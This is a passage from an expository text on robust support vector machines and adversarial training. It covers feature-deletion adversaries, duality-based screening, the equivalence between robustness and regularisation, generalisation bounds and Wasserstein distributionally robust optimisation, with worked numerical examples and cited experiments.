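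The constraint ω‖Σ^{1/2}w‖₂ ≤ t, with t a new variable, describes a second-order cone. If all the examples share one ellipsoid, the programme needs only this one cone constraint, and t replaces every σᵢ. If the sets are ℓ2 balls of different radii ρᵢ, the single constraint ‖w‖₂ ≤ t is also enough, because example i can use ρᵢt. If every example has an ellipsoid of a different shape, each example needs its own cone constraint.

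Convexity also lets the learner check how close a candidate classifier is to the best one before finding the best one. Every feasible solution of the dual problem gives a lower bound on the optimal objective. The duality gap G is the difference between the current classifier's objective and this bound. For ℓ2 balls and the penalty ½‖w‖₂², Nguyen and colleagues prove that the optimal weights lie within √(2G) of the current ones, so a gap of 0.005 puts them within 0.1.

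They use this to discard training examples early. If an example's worst-case margin exceeds 1 for every w within that distance of the current weights, the example cannot affect the solution. Suppose an example has length 1, a perturbation radius of 0.2 and a worst-case margin of 1.5. Moving the weights by up to 0.1 can lower that margin by at most 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.12, to 1.38. This is still above 1, so the learner can safely drop the example.

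Nguyen and colleagues tested screening with 16 combinations of C and radius on each of two datasets. Screening made training between 1.07 and 18.96 times faster on 569 breast-cancer records, and between 1.54 and 9.85 times faster on 4,601 emails. The comparison was with a general-purpose solver, because no dedicated Python library existed for the robust SVM.

### An adversary who deletes features

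Globerson and Roweis wanted a classifier that doesn't rely too heavily on any one feature. A camera may lose pixels, and a word that marks spam this month may disappear from spam the next. Their adversary sets K features of each example to zero, and the set can differ between examples.

Feature j contributes y wⱼxⱼ to the margin, so the adversary deletes the K features that contribute most. If the contributions are 5, 3, 1 and −2, the margin is 7. With K = 2, the adversary deletes the first two features, which lowers the margin by 8, to −1, and raises the hinge loss from 0 to 2.

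The possible deletions form a finite set of 0/1 choices αⱼ that add up to K. Globerson and Roweis let each αⱼ take any value between 0 and 1 instead, which amounts to replacing the set by its convex hull. The damage is linear in α, so a corner of the larger set attains the maximum, and at the corners every αⱼ is 0 or 1. The adversary's problem is then a linear programme:

maximise Σⱼ αⱼ y wⱼxⱼ subject to 0 ≤ αⱼ ≤ 1 and Σⱼ αⱼ = K

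The learner cannot simply paste this into the SVM, because it is a maximisation inside a minimisation and it multiplies the unknown α by the unknown w. Linear-programming duality, which Bertsimas and Sim used for the same purpose, removes both obstacles. The dual is

minimise Kz + Σⱼ vⱼ subject to vⱼ ≥ 0 and z + vⱼ ≥ y wⱼxⱼ

Here z acts as a threshold, and vⱼ covers whatever part of feature j's contribution lies above it. Any K contributions add up to at most K times z plus the corresponding vⱼ, so every allowed choice of z and v gives an upper bound on the damage. In the example, z = 3 and v = (2, 0, 0, 0) give 2 × 3 + 2 = 8, which is exactly the damage. The learner can now choose z and v together with w. A poor choice only overstates the loss, so the minimisation has no reason to settle on one. (In this formula the adversary deletes exactly K features. Adding the constraint z ≥ 0 lets it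 delete fewer when that would hurt more.)

The result is a large quadratic programme. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 features, it has about a million variables, because every example needs its own v, whereas an SVM has about 2,000. Globerson and Roweis considered problems of that size feasible. *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* solves an approximation to a similar problem by linear programming.

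Their main experiment used 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They picked 12 pairs of digits that an SVM found hard to tell apart, such as 4 and 9, and trained on only 50 intact images of each digit. They then deleted between 0 and 150 pixels from the test images and measured the error on 300 of them, repeating everything with 20 random subsets. As more pixels were deleted, the robust classifier's error grew more slowly than the SVM's. When the robust classifier's adversary deleted 50 pixels during training, a five looked much like a three, and an eight like a five.

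For spam, Globerson and Roweis trained on 50 emails and tested on 300, using a public collection with 57 features and one author's mailbox with 185. On the public collection, the robust classifier beat the SVM even when no features were missing. They suggest this may be because the data change over time or because the SVM overfits so few examples. On the private mailbox, the robust classifier was better until about 20 features were missing. Beyond that, both classifiers did no better than labelling every email as legitimate.

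These tests deleted features at random, although the training assumed the worst possible deletions. They are therefore evidence that worst-case training helps with faulty sensors and missing words, but they don't measure resistance to a spammer who picks the words. Random deletions do less harm than chosen ones, so K should not simply equal the expected number of deletions. With 50 pixels missing, the best K for telling 4 from 7 was about 25. Globerson and Roweis selected K on separate images with the same number of pixels deleted, so their choice relied on knowing how many pixels would be missing.

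### Faster solvers for large problems

General-purpose solvers become slow with tens of thousands of features. An alternative is adversarial training as used for neural networks, which alternates between attacking the examples and taking a gradient step on the weights. For a linear classifier and an ℓ∞ ball, a single FGSM step finds the exact worst-case change. FGSM moves every input coordinate by ε along the sign of the loss gradient. Here that gradient is a negative multiple of yw, so the step is −yε sign(w).

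Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the learner's step is the difficult one. Once the adversary has chosen its perturbation, the objective contains the ℓ1 norm of w, which has a kink wherever a weight is zero. Kinks slow gradient methods down, and the guaranteed bound on the distance from the optimal loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/√k after k steps.

Their remedy is an extra variable t. Leaving out the constant b, and writing h for the loss as a function of the margin, they solve

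minimise over w and t: (1/n) Σᵢ h(yᵢ w·xᵢ − ρt) subject to ρt ≥ ε‖w‖∗

where ρ is a fixed scaling constant. Since h never rises with the margin, a larger t can never lower the loss, so the learner can always reduce t until ρt equals ε‖w‖∗. The new problem therefore has the same solution as the old one. The kinks of the norm are now in the constraint, and the objective is smooth if h is smooth. This holds for the logistic loss and the squared hinge loss, but not for the plain hinge loss of the standard SVM, which has a kink of its own at a margin of 1.

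The algorithm takes a gradient step on w and t together. If the result violates the constraint, the algorithm moves to the nearest point that satisfies it. For ℓ2 attacks, this projection has a short formula. With ρ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the constraint requires t to be at least half the length of w. Suppose the gradient step ends at w = (3, 4), which has length 5, and t = 0. The nearest allowed point is w = (2.4, 3.2) and t = 2, so the projection shortens w to length 4 without changing its direction. For ℓ∞ attacks, the projection subtracts the same amount from the absolute value of every weight, stopping at zero, and raises t until the constraint holds. Finding that amount takes little more computation than sorting the weights.

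With a smooth objective, the guaranteed error after k steps shrinks in proportion to 1/k. A version with momentum, which also uses the direction of the previous step, improves this to 1/k². Ignoring constants, which differ between methods, reaching an error of 0.0001 would take 100 million steps at the rate 1/√k, 10,000 at 1/k and 100 at 1/k². Ribeiro and colleagues also found their methods faster than FGSM-based training on images of handwritten digits.

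For regression with a squared loss, they use a different method. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the worst loss on an example is

(|y − w·x| + ε Σⱼ |wⱼ|)²

The square of a sum of positive numbers aₜ equals the smallest value of Σₜ aₜ²/ηₜ over positive weights ηₜ that add up to 1. For 3 and 1, the best weights are 3/4 and 1/4, which give 12 + 4 = 16, the square of 4. With the ηₜ fixed, the training problem contains only squares of the errors and of the model's coefficients, so it is a weighted ridge regression (least squares with a squared penalty) and has an explicit solution. The algorithm alternates between solving this regression and updating the ηₜ. A small constant prevents division by zero when an error or a coefficient is zero. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) uses the method instead of general-purpose solvers, and *Kernel Learning with Adversarial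 Features* (2025) extends it to kernels.

The largest test predicted a trait of wheat plants from their genomes. The data covered 504 wheat lines with 55,067 genetic markers each, so there were over a hundred times as many coefficients as examples. The tailored solver finished in under five minutes, while the generic package CVXPY had not converged after a day. The choice of generic solver makes a large difference, though. In a comparison with 30,000 coefficients, the tailored method took 42 seconds, the commercial solver MOSEK took 100 seconds, and CVXPY's default took 165 seconds.

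On the wheat data, the adversarially trained model reached an R² of 0.35, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Lasso, which is least squares with an ℓ1 penalty, reached 0.38. The interquartile ranges, 0.27 to 0.46 and 0.27 to 0.41, overlap almost entirely, so the results don't show that either method is better. Ribeiro and colleagues tuned the Lasso penalty by cross-validation, repeatedly training on parts of the data and testing on the rest, but they set ε by a fixed rule that would very probably make all the coefficients zero if the trait were pure noise.

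They also attacked both kinds of model on seven smaller datasets, changing each input coordinate by up to 0.2. Adversarial training gave the higher R² on all seven. The difference was largest for predicting the age of abalone, a shellfish, from its measurements (0.18 against −0.37 for Lasso) and smallest for predicting diamond prices (0.64 against 0.61).

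## When is robustness the same as regularisation?

With a per-example budget, the worst-case hinge loss contains the term ε‖w‖∗, which looks like a regularisation penalty but sits inside the loss. With a total budget, the term moves outside and becomes an ordinary penalty, provided the data are not linearly separable, meaning that every linear classifier gets at least one training example wrong. Xu and colleagues proved that in this case, for every w and b,

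max over Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c of Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ + δᵢ) + b)) = Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)) + c‖w‖∗

The right-hand side is the objective of an SVM with a norm penalty, so training such an SVM on non-separable data also solves a min-max problem. Each misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the objective is also an upper bound on the number of training errors. If it equals 12.4, the classifier gets at most 12 training examples wrong under any change within the budget.

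The textbook SVM minimises ½‖w‖₂² plus C times the total hinge loss. Squaring the norm in the penalty changes only the coefficient. Setting the gradients of both objectives to zero shows that the textbook SVM solves the min-max problem with budget c = ‖w‖₂/C, where w is the trained weight vector. If C is 10 and w has length 5, the SVM guards against changes with a total size of 0.5. The budget depends on the data as well as on the coefficient, as in robust least squares.

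The equality also shows the effect of adding an adversary to an SVM that keeps its usual penalty. If the penalty is c₁‖w‖∗ and the adversary has a total budget of c₂, the result is an SVM with the penalty (c₁ + c₂)‖w‖∗, which is equivalent to a single adversary with a total budget of c₁ + c₂. If the adversary has a per-example budget instead, the two terms don't combine, because the penalty is outside the loss and the adversary's term is inside it.

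### The proof

Xu and colleagues prove the result for a family of uncertainty sets. They start from an atomic uncertainty set N₀, which contains the changes the adversary may make to one example if it uses its entire budget on that example. N₀ must contain the zero change, and for every w the largest value of w·δ over N₀ must be finite and equal to the largest value of −w·δ. Balls and ellipsoids centred at zero meet these conditions.

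A sublinear aggregated uncertainty set consists of lists (δ₁, …, δₙ), each with one change per example. It must include every list in which one example moves by some change in N₀ and the others stay where they are. In every list it includes, each example i must move by αᵢ times some change in N₀, where the αᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1.

The total budget is such a set, with N₀ the ball of radius c. Another is the set in which the adversary may move only one example, by up to c. A third requires Σᵢ √(c‖δᵢ‖) ≤ c, which reduces the total movement allowed when the adversary spreads it evenly over more examples. An adversary who moves 100 examples equally can move each by only c/10,000. All three sets give the same worst-case loss.

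Fix w and b, and let σ be the largest value of w·δ over δ in N₀, which is c‖w‖∗ for the ball. The proof shows that the most the adversary can raise the total loss is σ.

The adversary can gain at least σ because the data are not separable. Some example t is on the wrong side of the boundary, so its hinge loss is already positive, and every further fall in its margin adds the same amount to the loss. By spending everything on t, the adversary lowers that margin by σ and raises the loss by σ. (If N₀ is not closed, it may only get arbitrarily close.)

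To prove the opposite inequality, suppose example i receives the share αᵢ. Its margin falls by at most αᵢσ, and the hinge loss never rises by more than the margin falls. Since the shares add up to 1, the total rise is at most σ. This half of the proof requires no assumption about the data.

The adversary does best by taking an example that the classifier already gets wrong and pushing it further to the wrong side, which need not cause any new errors. This helps the adversary only because the hinge loss keeps growing at a constant rate as the margin falls. Under the logistic loss, lowering a margin from −2 to −2.5 adds about 0.45 to the loss instead of 0.5, so the equality between the robust and regularised problems is no longer exact.

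### An example in one dimension

Take positive examples at 1 and −2 and a negative example at −1. No threshold separates them, because the negative lies between the two positives. Let w = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.5.

| Example | Margin | Ordinary loss | Loss with a total budget of 0.5 | Loss if every example may move by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive at 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| positive at −2 | −2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
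| negative at −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| total | | 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

With a total budget, the adversary can raise the loss the most by moving one example from −2 to −2.5. The loss then rises by 0.5, which equals c‖w‖∗. With the same budget for each example, the adversary also pushes the other two examples towards the boundary, and the loss rises by three times as much.

This difference underlies Xu and colleagues' objection that per-example budgets are too conservative. The smallest per-example set that contains every change of total size c lets each of the n examples move by c, so the coefficient of ‖w‖∗ can be as large as nc. They think this explains why Trafalis and Gilbert observed that an SVM with a norm penalty often outperforms one trained against per-example budgets when the disturbance is neutral noise. But the per-example budget ε need not equal c. With ε = c/n, every change the per-example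 adversary can make also fits within the total budget, so the per-example adversary is the weaker of the two.

A separate budget for each point is easy to confuse with a total budget shared across all points. In the abstract of the thesis *Gaussian Robust Classification*, Ido Ginodi describes the ordinary SVM as equivalent to training against an adversary who can move each point within a ball of fixed radius. The formula later in the thesis correctly uses a total budget.

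### Where the equality fails

If we drop the example at −2 and set w = 2, the remaining examples both have a margin of 2. Moving one of them by 0.5 can lower its margin only to 1, where the hinge loss is still zero. The worst-case loss is therefore 0, but the regularised objective is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

Without the assumption of non-separability, the amount that an adversary with total budget c can add to the loss is

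max(0, c‖w‖∗ − max(0, m − 1))

where m is the smallest margin of any training example. If m is above 1, the adversary first has to use up the excess before the loss starts to rise. (It still does best to concentrate on one example, because the hinge loss is convex in the size of the change.) The regularised objective is then only an upper bound on the worst-case loss, as Xu and colleagues note.

The trained classifiers can differ too. With a positive example at 1, a negative example at −1 and c = 0.5, the regularised problem has a single solution, w = 1 and b = 0, which puts the boundary halfway between the examples. The min-max problem has infinitely many solutions with a worst-case loss of zero, and their boundaries can lie anywhere strictly between −0.5 and 0.5. Once every example is further than c from the boundary, a large enough w reduces the worst-case loss to zero, so the min-max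 problem no longer favours a wider margin, while the norm penalty still does.

Separable data are common when there are more features than examples. With Globerson and Roweis's 50 training emails and 57 features, a linear classifier can almost always fit every email perfectly, whatever the labels. The exact equality between robustness and regularisation therefore fails in many high-dimensional problems where people use SVMs, although it holds again if the adversary controls the whole data distribution.

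### A penalty inside the loss or outside it

A per-example adversary stops affecting an example once that example's margin reaches 1 + ε‖w‖∗. Suppose there are 1,000 examples and ε = 0.1. If 400 of them have a positive worst-case loss, a small increase in ‖w‖∗ adds 40 times that increase to the total loss, on top of the effect of any change in the ordinary margins. Once training has reduced that number to 20, the same increase adds twice its size. If the adversary instead has a total budget of 40 shared across all examples, and the data are non-separable, the increase adds 40 times its size throughout training.

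Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, drew this contrast for logistic regression, a linear classifier with the logistic loss. Their classifier confused handwritten threes and sevens only 1.6% of the time, but 99% of the time when an adversary could change each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training against this adversary means minimising the average worst-case logistic loss, which has the term ε‖w‖₁ inside the exponential. (Their formula also multiplies this term by y, which is correct only for positive examples.) They compared this with ℓ1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the ordinary loss.

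The logistic loss never reaches zero, so the inner penalty shrinks as the margin grows but never disappears. A small increase in ε‖w‖₁ adds half that amount to an example's loss when its worst-case margin is 0, but less than 1% of that amount when the margin is 5. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that weight decay is more "worst case" than adversarial training, because it stays active even when the classifier has a good margin. They also warn that the penalty may never fade if the model cannot fit its training data well, in which case adversarial training makes the fit worse.

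They argue that weight decay exaggerates the damage an adversary can do even more when there are more than two classes. It penalises each class's weights as if the adversary could attack every class score separately, but a single change to the input rarely aligns with all the weight vectors.

They also tried both methods on maxout networks, a kind of neural network, using images of handwritten digits. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 gave good results. Weight decay on the first layer was too strong even with a coefficient of 0.0025, and the network got stuck with an error above 5% on its training set. With smaller coefficients, training succeeded but weight decay brought no benefit.

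The network's later layers also affect the damage, so the factor of 100 between the two numbers does not measure how much weight decay exaggerates. But the result for linear SVMs helps explain why a small coefficient can be a strong penalty. Dividing the total loss by n turns the coefficient c into c/n, so on 60,000 images an ℓ1 penalty of 0.0025 on the average loss corresponds to a total budget of 150. The adversary may use all of it on one image, moving every pixel by 150 when real pixel values only run from 0 to 1. Weight decay is the exact worst case for this adversary, which is unlike any attacker who has to submit real images.

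### Matching the penalty to the attack

Both kinds of budget lead to the dual norm of w, so the penalty to choose is the dual of the norm that limits the attack.

| Norm that limits the attack | Typical attack | Matching penalty | Weights it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | large changes to a few features | ℓ∞ | many of similar size |
| ℓ2 | changes of moderate size to many features | ℓ2 | small overall |
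| ℓ∞ | slight changes to every feature | ℓ1 | many equal to zero |

A classifier with weight vector (4, 0) relies on one feature, while one with weight vector (3, 3) uses both. An ℓ1 attack of size 1 can concentrate on a single feature, shifting the first classifier's score by up to 4 and the second's by up to 3, so the second is safer. An ℓ∞ attack of size 1 can change every feature slightly, shifting the scores by up to 4 and 6, so the first is safer.

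Demontis and co-workers tested the rule in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017), using sparse and dense attacks on linear classifiers for spam, malicious PDF files and handwritten digits. An SVM with an ℓ∞ penalty was the safest against sparse attacks. The standard SVM and an SVM with an "elastic-net" penalty, which combines the ℓ1 norm and the squared ℓ2 norm, did best against dense attacks of limited ℓ2 size.

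Their companion study, *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), measures the effect on Drebin, a linear SVM that detects Android malware. Drebin's features are yes-or-no facts about an app, such as whether it requests a certain permission or contains a certain web address. Changing one feature adds 1 to the ℓ1 size of an attack, so that size equals the number of features changed. The researchers kept the standard SVM objective but set an upper and a lower bound on every weight, which has much the same effect as an ℓ∞ penalty. They trained on 30,000 apps with 10,000 features and repeated the experiment ten times.

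They then simulated an attacker who knows all the weights and changes the most influential features first. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless apps, the standard SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes, while the SVM with bounded weights took 15 changes to fall that far. The largest weight was about 2.5 in the standard SVM and 0.5 in the bounded one, so a single change could lower the standard SVM's score five times as much. Without an attack, the bounded SVM did only slightly worse than the best classifier in the comparison, which detected over 96% of the malware.

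Attackers could evade the standard SVM mostly by adding harmless features that are rare in malware, such as the permission to use stored credentials, which only 0.05% of the malicious apps requested. To evade the bounded SVM, they mostly had to remove features that are common in malware, which is harder to do without breaking the app. Bounding the weights doesn't help if an attacker changes enough features to make malware look almost exactly like a harmless app, because then no classifier that uses those features can tell the two apart.

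These results support the choice of norm more than the equivalence with a total budget, because the attacker could change each app separately and so had a budget per example. The ℓ∞ norm also slightly overestimates the damage. An ℓ1 adversary with a budget of 15 would change one feature by 15, which is impossible for a yes-or-no feature. The real attacker changes 15 features by 1 each, and the damage is at most the sum of the 15 largest weights. That sum equals 15 times the largest weight only if those 15 weights are all the same size, which tight bounds encourage.

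When the changes come from noise, the data can guide the choice of norm and budget. Xu and colleagues suggest splitting the training examples into two equal halves, treating one as a disturbed copy of the other, and using the directions and sizes of the differences to set both. They also interpret the common practice of rescaling all features to a similar variance as an assumption that the noise is larger in some features than in others, and so fills an ellipsoid rather than a ball.

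Knowing the distribution of the total size of the noise also helps the learner choose c. For example, the learner can set c to the value that the total stays below with 95% probability. Then, with at least that probability, the hinge loss on the true inputs is no larger than the SVM objective. If the learner would rather average the worst-case loss over all possible totals, only their mean is needed, because the penalty is proportional to c.

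*On Robustness and Regularization of Structural Support Vector Machines* (Torkamani and Lowd, 2014) extends the result to structured prediction, where the output is a set of linked labels, such as the part of speech of every word in a sentence. If the adversary can perturb the features within an ellipsoid, robust training is again equivalent to adding a dual-norm penalty. If the perturbations lie within a polyhedron instead, the penalty is linear in a transformed version of the weights. On real data that had drifted between training and testing, the robust models performed better than the ordinary ones.

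### Does robustness explain why SVMs generalise?

Xu and colleagues go further, describing their work as "establishing robustness as the reason regularized SVMs generalize well". They explain generalisation by treating the test set as a perturbed copy of the training set, rather than by arguing that the penalty limits the classifier's complexity.

Suppose each test example can be paired with a different training example that has the same label and is at most ε away in the ℓ2 norm. An adversary who can move each training example by up to ε could then turn the training set into the test set, so the average hinge loss on the test set is at most the average on the training set plus ε‖w‖₂. This holds wherever the test examples come from, even if the data drift or an opponent manipulates them.

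If both sets are independent samples from the same distribution on a bounded region, nearly every test example eventually finds a partner. Xu and colleagues divide the region into small cubes with diagonal ε and pair up training and test examples that share a cube and a label. As the samples grow, both fill the cubes in nearly the same proportions, so the unpaired share γ tends to zero. Each unpaired test example adds at most one error, which gives

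test error ≤ γ + ε‖w‖₂ + average hinge loss on the training set

With γ = 0.03, ε = 0.02, ‖w‖₂ = 2 and a training loss of 0.08, the test error is at most 15%.

The goal of the proof is consistency, which means that the error approaches the lowest any classifier could achieve as the sample grows. Here ε is also the SVM's penalty coefficient, and it has to shrink as the sample grows, but not too fast. Setting w and b to zero gives an average hinge loss of 1, so the trained SVM's objective is at most 1 and ‖w‖₂ is at most 1/ε. A smaller ε therefore allows larger weights, which can increase the hinge loss of an unpaired example. To control that loss, γ has to vanish faster than ε. The other steps come from a 2005 proof by Ingo Steinwart and require a kernel rich enough to approximate any continuous function.

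The proof is valid, but it guarantees almost nothing for data sets of realistic size. With two features between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the construction requires 450 cells, counting each label separately. The bound on the probability that γ exceeds 0.1 is then above 1, and so useless, until there are about 250,000 training examples. With ten features, the construction requires more than 2 × 10¹⁵ cells. Xu and colleagues give an example schedule for shrinking ε, but even with two features, ε would not fall to 0.1 until the sample reached about 10²⁰ examples.

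Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, developed the argument into a general theory. They call a learning algorithm robust if its error on a test example is close to its error on any similar training example, and they apply the idea to Lasso and neural networks as well as SVMs. Their bounds also depend on the number of cells needed to cover the input space, and *Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* (2013) describes them as generally not tight for that reason. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) replaces them with bounds that depend only on the training sample and were exponentially better in experiments on common datasets. The slow rates are therefore partly due to the original proof.

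The claim that robustness is "the reason" regularised SVMs generalise well is harder to defend. Xu and colleagues replaced the part of Steinwart's proof that relied on complexity and stability, so both proofs establish the same theorem. In both, the penalty helps by keeping w small. The new proof also needs only the upper bound on the worst-case loss, which holds for separable data too, and not the exact equivalence between robust and regularised SVMs.

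Xu and colleagues support their view with a good example. A kernel SVM compares inputs through a similarity score. Suppose the score is 1 for identical inputs and 0 for all others. The SVM can then fit its training examples almost perfectly, but it gives every new input the same label, and its error stays as high as 50% whatever the size of the penalty. A norm penalty is therefore not enough if tiny changes to the input can completely change the classifier's output.

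Whether robustness is necessary for generalisation depends on the definition of robustness. Xu and Mannor showed that a weak form is necessary and sufficient for an algorithm to generalise in the limit of unlimited data. This equivalence does little to explain why SVMs generalise, since one still has to explain why they satisfy the condition. The stronger form, which gives bounds for finite samples, is not necessary. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) points out that a model that generalises well may come from an algorithm that is not robust.

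## What if the adversary may change the whole data distribution?

An SVM with a norm penalty matches an adversary with a total budget only when no linear classifier fits the training data perfectly. That exception disappears if the adversary may move probability instead of whole examples, as in distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). For an SVM, the problem becomes

minimise over w and b: max over Q in 𝒜 of E_Q[max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b))]

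Here Q is a probability distribution over labelled inputs, E_Q is the expected value under Q, and 𝒜 is the ambiguity set.

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, place the method between stochastic programming, which assumes a single distribution, and robust optimisation, which optimises only for the worst outcome. If 𝒜 contains only the distribution of the training data, the learner minimises the average loss. If 𝒜 contains every distribution on some set of inputs, the adversary puts all the probability on the worst point. Kuhn and colleagues credit the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

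The objective is still a maximum of functions that are convex in w and b, so the learner's problem is convex whatever 𝒜 contains. Computing the maximum is the hard part, because 𝒜 usually contains infinitely many distributions.

### Classes described by their means and covariances

Lanckriet and co-workers introduced the minimax probability machine in 2002. It describes each class only by a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, and finds the linear classifier that minimises the worst-case probability of error over all class distributions with those means and covariances.

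For the positive class, the score w·x + b has mean w·μ₊ + b and standard deviation ‖Σ₊^{1/2}w‖₂. Let r be the mean divided by the standard deviation. If r is positive, the highest possible probability of an error is

1/(1 + r²)

To see why when r = 2, we can rescale the score z to have mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The function (z − 2.5)²/6.25 is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever z ≤ 0, so its expected value, (1 + 0.5²)/6.25 = 0.2, is at least the probability of an error. The adversary can reach this 20% bound by placing a fifth of the probability at 0, on the boundary, and the rest at 2.5. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the error would be 2.3%.

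The same bound holds for the negative class. For a given w, the best b gives both classes the same r, which is then

w·(μ₊ − μ₋) / (‖Σ₊^{1/2}w‖₂ + ‖Σ₋^{1/2}w‖₂)

Rescaling w doesn't change this ratio, so the learner can fix the numerator at 1 and minimise the denominator:

minimise over w: ‖Σ₊^{1/2}w‖₂ + ‖Σ₋^{1/2}w‖₂ subject to w·(μ₊ − μ₋) = 1

This is a second-order cone programme. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019) note in *Regularization via Mass Transportation* that the method forces both classes to have the same worst-case accuracy. This is a drawback for a spam filter, where losing a real email is worse than letting spam through. Later versions allow the two accuracies to differ.

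Shivaswamy, Bhattacharyya and Smola (2006) applied the idea to individual training examples, using the kind of constraint that Bhattacharyya and co-workers had used for noisy features in 2004. For an example with mean x̄ᵢ and covariance Σᵢ that may miss the margin by ξᵢ, a required probability p gives

yᵢ(w·x̄ᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ + r‖Σᵢ^{1/2}w‖₂, with r = √(p/(1 − p))

This is again the constraint for an ellipsoid of radius r around x̄ᵢ. The radius is 1 for p = 50%, 3 for 90% and almost 10 for 99%, so high confidence requires a large radius when the learner knows only the mean and the covariance.

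Kuhn and colleagues object that very different distributions can share the same moments, so these ambiguity sets always include implausible distributions. More data doesn't help, because even if the learner knew the mean and covariance exactly, the adversary could still choose the two-point distribution in the example. *Globalized distributionally robust chance-constrained support vector machine based on core sets* (2025) refines the approach by adding a limit on the expected distance between the random input and selected data points near the boundary.

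### A ball around the training data

A Wasserstein ball is centred on the distribution that gives each of the n training examples probability 1/n. Its radius ρ limits how much the adversary can change that distribution, measured as the probability moved times the distance. Moving 10% of the probability by 2 units, for example, counts as 0.2. The ball can shrink as data accumulate.

Suppose the adversary can't change labels but can move inputs anywhere. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove that the worst expected hinge loss is then

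(1/n) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)) + ρ‖w‖∗

The adversary can raise the average hinge loss by at most ρ‖w‖∗, because moving an input by a distance t raises its hinge loss by at most t‖w‖∗, and the average distance moved is at most ρ.

The adversary can also get as close to this value as it likes. It picks any one example and moves a share γ of it, which is a probability of γ/n, by a distance of ρn/γ in the most harmful direction. This costs exactly ρ. If the example's margin m is at most 1, the expected loss rises by ρ‖w‖∗. If m is above 1, the moved probability first has to use up the excess, and the rise is at least

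ρ‖w‖∗ − (γ/n)(m − 1)

As γ shrinks, the second term vanishes, so separability no longer matters. An adversary who must move a whole example has to use some of its budget to overcome the entire excess margin, but one who can move a tiny share of the example uses almost none of its budget on this.

With a positive example at 1, a negative example at −1, w = 2, b = 0 and ρ = 0.25, both margins are 2. The ordinary loss is therefore 0, and the formula gives a worst expected loss of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The table shows how the adversary approaches 0.5 using only the positive example.

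| Share of the example moved | Distance | New position | Hinge loss there | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 5 | −4 | 9 | 0.45 |
| 1% | 50 | −49 | 99 | 0.495 |

No distribution in the ball reaches 0.5. The worst case is a limit in which almost no probability moves, but it moves extremely far.

The same argument works for the logistic loss, for which the total-budget equality was only approximate. Its slope approaches that of the hinge loss as the margin falls, and the adversary moves probability to margins low enough that the two slopes are nearly equal. The worst expected logistic loss is therefore exactly the average logistic loss plus ρ‖w‖∗.

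### When inputs have limits

A pixel can't have a brightness of −49, so suppose that inputs in the two-point example must stay in [−1, 1]. The adversary can then move probability from 1 no farther than −1, where a positive example has a hinge loss of 3. Moving one unit of probability that far uses 2 units of budget, so a budget of 0.25 lets the adversary move 0.125, and the worst expected loss is 0.125 × 3 = 0.375. Moving probability a shorter distance adds less loss per unit of budget, because the first half unit of movement only uses up the excess margin. The term ρ‖w‖∗ now overstates the added loss, and the solution is no longer simply a norm-penalised SVM.

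To find the worst case for general limits, imagine charging the adversary a price λ per unit of cost. For any λ ≥ 0, the worst expected loss is at most

λρ + (1/n) Σᵢ max over allowed x′ of [max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·x′ + b)) − λ‖x′ − xᵢ‖]

The first term is the most the adversary can pay in total, and the second is what remains after payment when it picks the best destination for each example. By duality, the best price makes this bound exact. The infinite choice of distributions is thus reduced to a single number and a separate problem for each example. (*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) fixes the price in advance to train neural networks.)

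If the allowed inputs satisfy a list of linear inequalities Gx ≤ g, the whole training problem becomes

minimise over w, b, λ, s and p: λρ + (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ

subject to, for every i:

- sᵢ ≥ 0 and sᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + pᵢ·(g − Gxᵢ)
- ‖Gᵀpᵢ + yᵢw‖∗ ≤ λ and pᵢ ≥ 0

The variable sᵢ is the adversary's gain from example i after subtracting the transport penalty. The vector pᵢ has one entry for each inequality, and g − Gxᵢ measures how far the example is from violating each one. Without the inequalities, pᵢ disappears, λ has to be at least ‖w‖∗, and the problem reduces to the norm-penalised SVM. With them, a positive entry of pᵢ can lower λ, the penalty per unit of transport, but it raises sᵢ in proportion to the corresponding entry of g − Gxᵢ.

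In the two-point example, the limits are x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ 1. The positive example cannot move up and can move down by 2, so its entries of g − Gx are 0 and 2. Setting p = (0, 0.5) gives λ = |2 − 0.5| = 1.5 and s = 1 − 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 0. The negative example has the same λ and s by symmetry, so the objective is 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, as before.

The programme is convex, but it can be large. For 500 images of 784 pixels, with a lower and an upper limit on every pixel, the vectors pᵢ have 784,000 entries. The exact reformulation relies on the hinge loss being the larger of two linear functions. For each function, the adversary maximises that linear function minus a norm, which is a concave problem. The logistic loss has no linear pieces, and Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues call the corresponding problem intractable, though one can still apply a decomposition algorithm to it.

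### Adversaries who also change labels

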